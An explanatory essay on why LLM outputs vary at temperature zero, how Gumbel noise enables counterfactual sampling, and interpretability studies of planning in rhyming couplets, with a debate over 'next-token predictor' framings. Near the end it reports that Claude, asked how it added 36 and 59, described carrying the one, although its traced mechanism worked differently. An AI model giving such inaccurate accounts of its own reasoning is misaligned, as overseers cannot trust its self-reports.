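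A transformer adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the order depends on how busy the server is:

1. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, because this is faster.
2. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can work out whole sums by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial totals.
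3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and so may change the last digits.
4. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

The other users' text never enters the calculation, but the number of their requests can change its rounding.

During the forward pass, the computation from the input text to the token probabilities, the software normally combines the cores' partial totals in a fixed order, whichever core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common but different explanation, attributing the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. This would be right if each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, but Thinking Machines Lab and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) both point out that the forward pass normally contains no additions of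 this kind.

Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits every time. However, multiplying one row alone gives a different result for that row than multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore return exactly the same outputs. Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware, so their measurements remain useful.

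Outsiders can't confirm why a commercial service's outputs vary at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that language models used as judges gave different verdicts when rerun at that setting, and it treats the possible causes on the provider's side as hypotheses.

### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, standard attention software may split 1,000 stored positions into four equal parts on one run and a different number of parts on another. The modified version always splits them into pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, which is strong evidence for both the explanation and the remedy.

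The fix slowed generation moderately. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a better attention program. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

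Repeatable arithmetic also helps in reinforcement learning. The software that generates the model's outputs usually rounds differently from the software that trains the model on them, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, rewards collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for the difference or removed it by making the two computations identical.

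### Where a text can split

A difference in the last digits changes the greedy choice only when the leading tokens have almost equal scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two greedy runs reached a point where the next word was either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

The number format explains how a rounding error can cause such a large shift. Many servers use BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, BF16 represents only multiples of 0.125. If two token scores differ by 0.125, one token is e^0.125, or about 1.13, times as probable as the other. That is the ratio between "know" and "have" in the first run. In the second run, their scores were apparently tied.

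Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes a greedy token, counting only up to the first change in each text. For five models on mathematics and coding problems, the rates were between 0.3% and 1.3% per token. In four of the models, the alternative token was always among the three most probable. In the fifth, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the alternative was outside the top 50 in about 10% of changes, which near-ties do not explain.

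Changing the number format has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. The outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the outputs diverged. On the problems where the outputs matched, the median logit gap between the top two tokens at the comparison point was 5.9, which makes the top token about 365 times as probable as the next.

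The prediction account helps to explain where these splits occur. The training text may support "Queens, New York" and "New York City" about equally, in which case rounding could change which one the model picks. Rounding has little effect where one continuation is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, batching noticeably changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. This is partly because a small change δ in the log-odds of a token with probability p changes that probability by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

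Post-training that concentrates probability on one answer should therefore make that answer more stable. Ordinary rounding error would not reverse the 14-nat gap that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. One-token answers are fairly stable in any case. When Ansari had models choose a random number greedily, the choices agreed between two machines in 117 of 125 conditions.

But you can't predict from the training text which of two nearly tied tokens the model will pick on a given run. That depends on rounding in the computation, which varies with server traffic, while an ideal predictor's probabilities would stay the same. The 8 in 1,000 is how often rounding put "New York City" ahead under the batch sizes in that test, and a busier server could give a different share. The model's probability for "New York City" is a separate figure and could be close to one half.

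Chu and colleagues make outputs repeatable with less computation by letting the server run normally and recomputing a step in a fixed order only when the top two scores are close. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs were fully repeatable with 19% of the steps rechecked, though the DeepSeek-trained model needed rechecks on half of them. Gond and colleagues instead recheck every token afterwards, in groups of fixed size, and return to the last matching token if they find a difference. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast programs but uses padding to control the shape of the batches they receive. It reports 15% to 324% more throughput than fixing the order of addition everywhere.

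### After the first changed token

The tokens that follow "New York City" have a different context from those that follow "Queens, New York", so near-ties between candidate tokens can appear in one text where the other had none.

Gond and colleagues measured the effect on 350 chat prompts with Llama-3.1-8B. They generated 512 tokens for each prompt with no other requests running, then repeated the prompts on a busy server. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. This probably exaggerates how different the texts became, because the comparison is position by position. An extra word in one version shifts everything after it out of alignment, even if the wording is otherwise the same.

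Many changes in output are harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature zero. All were correct and differed only in things like variable names and comments. Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write solutions to programming problems in both number formats, and 26% of the texts were identical, but 98% had the same outcome when run. For 19% of mathematics problems, however, switching formats changed whether the same model's final answer was correct.

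Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the outcome. They took an answer from GPT-3.5, replaced one token at a time with a probable alternative and generated the rest repeatedly. Some replacements changed the final answer, including some at punctuation marks, though the researchers had expected most to affect only the wording. For example, if an answer about the British head of state first gives the current year, "2021" leads to Queen Elizabeth and "2024" leads to King Charles.

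### A small chance at every token

A well-known argument about long outputs starts from the same dependence on earlier tokens. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If each token has some chance of being wrong, the chance that a whole answer is correct shrinks as the answer gets longer. Critics of next-token prediction have concluded that long answers are almost bound to fail. Their arithmetic is right, but it relies on two assumptions that *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* sets out: there is a single correct text, and the chance of error is about the same at every position, given that everything before it is correct. Most prompts have many acceptable answers, so a changed token is often not an error. The paper also notes that a program could check the output and go back after a mistake.

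Some tokens are also more likely to change than others. In the Feynman test, rounding changed token 103 in 0.8% of the answers. If every token had been that likely to change, more than half of the answers would have split before that point, but none did.

Unequal chances of error make little difference to the total chance for a text of fixed length, but they matter when someone applies the average rate to a longer text. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that errors depend mainly on a small number of key tokens, and that this number grows more slowly than the text. Suppose ten tokens each have a 5% chance of error and all the others have a 0.01% chance. The average over 200 tokens is 0.26%. The table compares this case with one where every token has the average chance.

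| Chance of at least one error | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has a 0.26% chance | 41% | 99% |
| Still only ten key tokens | 41% | 51% |

Errors are not independent either. If a model misreads half of its questions and gets 2% of the tokens wrong in those answers but none in the others, its average error rate is still 1%. But only 49% of its 200-token answers contain an error, compared with 87% if errors were independent. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured their key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark, so their formula is better used to question the simple extrapolation than to replace it.

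### Repeating an evaluation

Researchers often run a benchmark once at temperature zero and treat the score as exact. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviation was 1 point. Using FP32, a 32-bit format, removed the variation on AIME and nearly all of it on the larger test, but required more memory and slowed computation.

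Agents have more opportunities to diverge because they use tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and agent software ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the overall score was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens before one planned to search for a particular class and the other to check the source code. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

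Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended temperatures. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that greedy decoding makes scores less stable, but it does suggest that greedy decoding did little to steady them. For one agent, greedy decoding moved the median point at which runs first differed from token 5 to token 56, still very early in a long task. Some of the variation may also come from the tools rather than the model's arithmetic.

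Short answers vary less between runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a test of tool calls on three commercial services at temperature zero, and only 0.7% to 2.7% of items changed between right and wrong. Rewording the prompt produced standard deviations of 5 to 21 points in the results, compared with about 1 point or less for reruns.

Detecting a smaller difference takes more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five reruns when a language model is the judge.

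A repeatable server would remove the need for reruns only if the aim were to reproduce a particular text. If two continuations are nearly tied in an evaluation and only one leads to a correct answer, the server will give the same result 1,000 times, and the score will look more certain than the model's probabilities justify. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference in general.

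## Explaining one particular output

Repeated runs show how often a model gives each answer, but they don't explain why it gave a particular one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

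Someone who asks why the line ends in "rabbit" might want to know why the software picked that token, why the model gave it a high probability, or why training produced a network that gives it a high probability. The random draw explains the first, but explaining the second requires looking at the network's internal computation, and explaining the third requires looking at its training.

### From probabilities to a token

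The researchers generated this couplet with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, so "rabbit" appeared because it had the highest score at that point. At higher temperatures, an explanation also has to include the random draw.

The Gumbel-max trick separates the noise from the model. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use it to write a draw at temperature 1 as

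token = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + G(w),

where ℓ(w) is the token's logit (its score before softmax) and G(w) is a random number drawn separately for each token. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then G = −ln(−ln U) has the required distribution, called the Gumbel distribution.

This gives the right probabilities because it is equivalent to a race between random events, one for each token. E = −ln U behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Since ℓ − ln E is largest where E/e^ℓ is smallest, the chosen token is the one with the shortest waiting time after each is divided by e^ℓ, which makes the token's event happen at a rate of e^ℓ. The chance that a token's event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is its softmax probability. At temperature T, the software picks the token with the largest ℓ + T × G, so the noise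 disappears at temperature zero.

Suppose the last word of the line has three candidates. We can use log-probabilities in place of logits because the two differ only by a constant.

| | "rabbit" | "habit" | "bandit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise in this draw | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.40 |
| Sum | −0.31 | 0.30 | −2.70 |

Here the output is "habit", although "rabbit" was twice as probable. The noise added to "habit" was 1.30 larger than the noise added to "rabbit", so "rabbit" would have been chosen only if it had been more than e^1.30, or about 3.7, times as probable. If an edit to the model changed the probabilities to 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09, the same noise would still produce "habit". With 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would produce "rabbit".

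Holding the noise fixed makes "what if" comparisons possible, because two ordinary samples, one before an edit and one after, may differ by chance alone. Ravfogel and colleagues started with an existing text, inferred noise values that would have produced it, and generated again with an edited model and the same noise. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, edits meant to affect only one thing, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing by changing the target score in the prompt and reusing the same noise to get a version of the same piece at a different level.

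However, the answer to a "what if" question depends on how the software draws tokens. Suppose that tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into consecutive intervals, each as long as one token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number. If the number is 0.65, it picks B. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36, B's interval runs from 0.10 to 0.64, so the software picks C with the same number, even though B's probability rose by a larger factor than C's. If the software used Gumbel noise instead and picked B before the edit, it would always pick B after the edit with the same noise. Both methods draw from the correct distribution, so nobody can tell from the outputs alone which comparison is right. Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has long been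 used in research on decision-making.

### Tracing "rabbit" through the network

Noise cannot explain why "rabbit" was a strong candidate. A model could write the line in two ways, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation and planning. A model that improvises chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last position. A model that plans represents the last word beforehand, and that representation influences the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

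Their method has four steps:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million features, few of which are active at any time, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit".
2. They ran the prompt through the substitute, keeping the original attention patterns and adding correction terms for whatever the features missed.
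3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, then removed the minor contributions to leave a readable graph.
4. They changed the features' values in the original model to check whether the output changed as the graph implied.

In the graph for "rabbit", important features were active on the line break, before the second line began. The end of "grab it" activated features for its sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features then raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

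Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature they had found in another poem. This affected the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

The features also influenced the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable after "His hunger was". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so both the ending and the phrase before it changed.

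This may look like more than next-token prediction, but good prediction requires it. If w stands for the last word of the line, then

p("like" | text so far) = Σ_w p(w | text so far) × p("like" | text so far, w).

Suppose a line has a 0.7 probability of ending in "rabbit" and a 0.3 probability of ending in "habit", and that "like" comes next in half of the lines that will end in "rabbit" but only 5% of those that will end in "habit". Then "like" should have a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365. If the probabilities were instead 0.1 for "rabbit" and 0.9 for "habit", the probability of "like" should fall to 0.095. An ideal predictor's next-token probabilities must therefore reflect how the line is likely to end.

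The interventions are evidence that the model represented the couplet's ending in advance. The equation holds no matter how a network computes its probabilities, so a well-formed couplet is not evidence of this.

### How far the couplet result goes

To test the result beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the corresponding word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, that is 35 of 50 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Few poems would otherwise end in either word, so the effect is large. It could also override the rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "light", the model wrote one ending in "green".

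One of the successful examples ends in "hare", although the added feature was for "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

Adding a feature shows that it can control the ending, but not that the model normally uses it. Suppressing "rabbit" provides evidence that the model does use that feature in the carrot couplet. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder lacked features for the other words or the model did not always plan. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published cases existence proofs from a biased sample. Even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

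### Tests on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment, because Claude's parameters are not public. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs much less computation. They averaged a model's internal values at the end of many first lines that rhymed with, say, "sing", did the same for lines that rhymed with "light", and added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's values at a single token.

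In one example, the added values changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one had without the change. Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model generate the last word again. It often produced a word with the intended rhyme, so the middle of the line must have contained some information about the ending.

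Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, were more doubtful. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and required evidence that a representation of the future word both produced that word and shaped the text before it. Changing the rhyme features produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the new middle of the line did not help the model reach that rhyme, since with the features still changed, the model completed it equally often after the old middle.

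These results may conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the altered features in place, so the model had direct information about the rhyme and could rely less on information from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes their test more sensitive to information from the middle of the line. The two groups also tested different sets of models.

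Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if "accountant" will follow, so the right article depends on a word the model has not yet written. The smallest models always predicted "a", the more common article, but the 14-billion-parameter model usually predicted "an" when it was correct. Its features for "accountant" were already active when it predicted the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many of a model's errors. These features had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", as one would expect if they mainly help the model overcome its default of "a".

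#### Where the rhyme is stored

A model could also rhyme by looking back at "grab it" when it produces the rhyming word, which involves less planning than choosing "rabbit" at the line break. Researchers can tell the two apart by where an intervention works. Changing the internal values at the last word of the first line is a little like changing that word in the prompt, so a new rhyme would follow even if the model had not planned its next line.

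Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared these locations in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's internal values at the line break, and it worked better in larger models. They then replaced those values with ones from a prompt with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of samples. The other models kept using the last word of the first line throughout, although the classifier could predict the rhyme at the line break in several of them.

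Information can be present in a network without affecting the output. A line break may pick up the sound of the previous word through attention without any later step using it. The 63% figure has a wide confidence interval, from 48% to 78%, because Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, they traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

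In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to replicate the couplet study with transcoders for two small open models. In one case, adding a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when the feature was added at one position. The first version of the paper called this position the planning site. A correction in July 2026 explains that the position was the last token of the prompt and that the same change at the line break does nothing. The prompt already contained the fourth line up to "And found a hidden passage", so the effective position was immediately before the rhyme. The experiment shows that the feature can select a word, but the model had no words left to write before the rhyme that a plan could have shaped.

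| Study | Models | Where an intervention changed the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line in all; line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | Last word of the first line; also the line break in Gemma-3-27B |
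| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Last token of the prompt |

Two groups found an effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, which gives the couplet result some independent support. In most models, however, the effect appeared at the word that sets the rhyme, so Maar and colleagues' description of implicit planning as universal is too strong for rhymes. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and showed almost no effect at the line break.

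#### Words the model may say later

The features for "rabbit" stood for a word that the model had not yet written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a general way to look for such words. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, h, at each position and updates it layer by layer. The method measures how a small change to h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones:

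J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and 1,000 prompts.

Multiplying h by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores ranks the words that h tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging picks out a general tendency to output a word, whereas a calculation on one prompt would mix that tendency with the word's particular use in that prompt.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppressing representations of this kind left the model fluent but made it worse at complex reasoning. These findings extend the couplet result from planned words to ideas that affect an answer without appearing in it.

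A ranked list is only a starting point for explaining one particular output. A high rank means h would tend to produce the word across many contexts, but the word may play no part in this one. To show that an entry mattered, researchers still have to change it and see what happens to the output. The basic method also covers only single-token concepts, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the network.

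### Why training produced the computation

A complete map of Claude's computation would still not explain why the network works that way. One way to investigate this is to search the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds passages of an output that occur word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them. It is useful for checking whether a model copied a sentence or where a claim might have come from.

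But a matching document didn't necessarily cause the output. Suppose the tool found "was like a starving" in a novel. The phrase is ordinary English, which may be why both the novelist and the model used it, and the model might have written the same line without that novel. Documents can also influence an output without matching it. The model could have learned to prepare a rhyme from thousands of poems that rhyme other words, even if none of them contains the word "rabbit".

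A causal question is how the probability of the output would change if a document were missing from training. Retraining the model without each document would be far too expensive, so influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. For a document z among N,

change in log p(output) after removing z ≈ (1/N) × g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_output is the direction of parameter change that raises the output's log-probability fastest, g_z is the direction that raises the loss on document z fastest, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. If training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that makes the output more likely, removing the document lowers the output's probability, even if the two texts share no words.

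Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential texts were related to the output more by theme than by wording. But the estimated influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order, a surprising weakness that simple matching shares. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions. For the mathematical questions, they usually lacked the answers and tended to show how to solve similar problems, so a search for the answer would have missed them.

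These are estimates. The formula relies on assumptions that large models don't meet, such as training having reached a minimum of the loss, and it uses an approximation of H, which is too large to calculate exactly. It is also designed for small changes. Suppose that 50 of the 100 relevant lines in a corpus end in "rabbit" and a model copies that frequency. Removing one of those 50 lines lowers the probability of "rabbit" from 0.500 to 0.495. Fifty such drops add up to about 0.25, but removing all 50 lines lowers the probability by 0.50. A document can therefore have almost no influence on its own and still belong to a group that the output depends on.

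Retraining on an altered corpus is the most direct check. Kim and colleagues did this when they filtered documents by word frequency, but they measured benchmark accuracy, not the source of a particular sentence. Nobody outside Anthropic can run any of these methods on the carrot couplet, because the model's training text is not public. A similar couplet from an OLMo model would be a better subject because researchers could both trace the computation behind it and search the model's training data.

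#### When planning is worth learning

A list of influential documents would not explain why training favoured planning over improvisation. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because a network needs a representation of the future word and a separate way to prepare for it in each kind of text. A network may learn to plan only once simpler methods no longer reduce the loss. This would explain why their models chose "an" correctly but planned little in couplets.

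The possible gain from planning is small. Suppose a choice like "an" comes up once every 100 tokens, and planning raises the probability of the right word from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, but the average loss falls by only 0.0085 bits per token. A small network may reduce its loss more by using its capacity elsewhere.

Teacher forcing may further weaken the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" during training, the next step still supplies the correct "an", so the model can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, so Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan there. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which suggests that post-training may contribute, but the base models planned too. The explanation for why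 larger models plan more is still a hypothesis, because neither group varied the training to test it.

Researchers have linked training, internal representations and behaviour more directly in the case of ethical principles. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state certain principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared among its internal representations. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the training worked through those representations, though it concerns a general tendency rather than a particular sentence.

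### "Just a next-token predictor"

The couplet is a useful test for a dispute about what next-token prediction explains. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan thinks we should keep in mind that LLMs predict next tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes him as saying it is "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He finds it remarkable that next-token prediction is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. His reminder is useful because fluent text makes it easy to credit a model with human beliefs or intentions that nobody has measured.

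It is useful for the couplet too. "Claude planned its poem" suggests an author with an idea in mind, whereas the experiments showed that certain features were active at a line break and affected later words by changing next-token probabilities. Shanahan's description therefore remains true, but it would have been just as true if the model had improvised. Anyone who used it to infer the mechanism would probably have made the same wrong guess as Lindsey and colleagues.

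Grzankowski and colleagues object to calling language models "just" next-token predictors. They first argue that a thing's function depends on what its makers developed it for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers developed it for play. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on this view it is still a water displacer, because its makers designed it to displace water and never redesigned it for lubrication. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers optimise them after pre-training to answer questions and give advice.

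This point about what assistants are for is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the couplet. Maar and colleagues found planning in base models, which nobody had optimised for any new function, so at least some planning can come from next-token prediction alone.

The other argument compares next-token prediction with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection. Critics of that view replied that genes work together in genomes and organisms, and that biologists have to study this organisation to understand evolution. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators succeed. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that tokens likewise make up a text, but that the model has also learned how sentences and paragraphs fit together, a structure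 that someone who considers only the tokens misses.

The couplet supports this well. The probability of "like" is easier to understand once one knows that the line was going to end with "rabbit". The analogy is weaker as an account of training, because organisms survive or die as wholes, whereas pre-training scores each token separately. Rewards for complete answers, which come later in training, are a closer parallel. The argument also partly attacks a position that few supporters of the prediction account hold. Grzankowski and colleagues say that next-token prediction alone cannot explain why a model trained on baseball questions is bad at baking advice. The prediction account explains this easily, because it includes the training text as well as the objective.

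*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes what a system was trained for from how it works. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training a network for prediction need not make its internal steps look like guesses about the next word. In the essay's example, Claude predicts where a line of fixed width will end, which is itself a next-token task. The model represents its place in the line as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating curves.

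This view fits the couplet best of the three. Training rewarded prediction, and the features at the line break partly explain how the model produced "rabbit". These claims are compatible because they answer different questions. That distinction also explains why reasoning from the training task, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers, can predict which tasks a model will do poorly on without revealing the steps it uses.

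But the essay also says that the processes in both people and AIs look like "good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one in a sum. Lindsey and colleagues examined how the model that wrote the couplet added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its output described carrying the one. The distinction between training and mechanism is sound, but it doesn't imply that the mechanism will be familiar.

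*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, but recommends specifying the whole deployed system, including its tools and how it picks tokens. When a program carries out a model's output as commands and returns the results, the model's predictions also determine which actions the system takes. On a set of genomics questions, a model that could query databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The couplet needed no tools, but its wording still depended on how tokens were picked, since at temperature 1 the same network with the same features might have written "habit".
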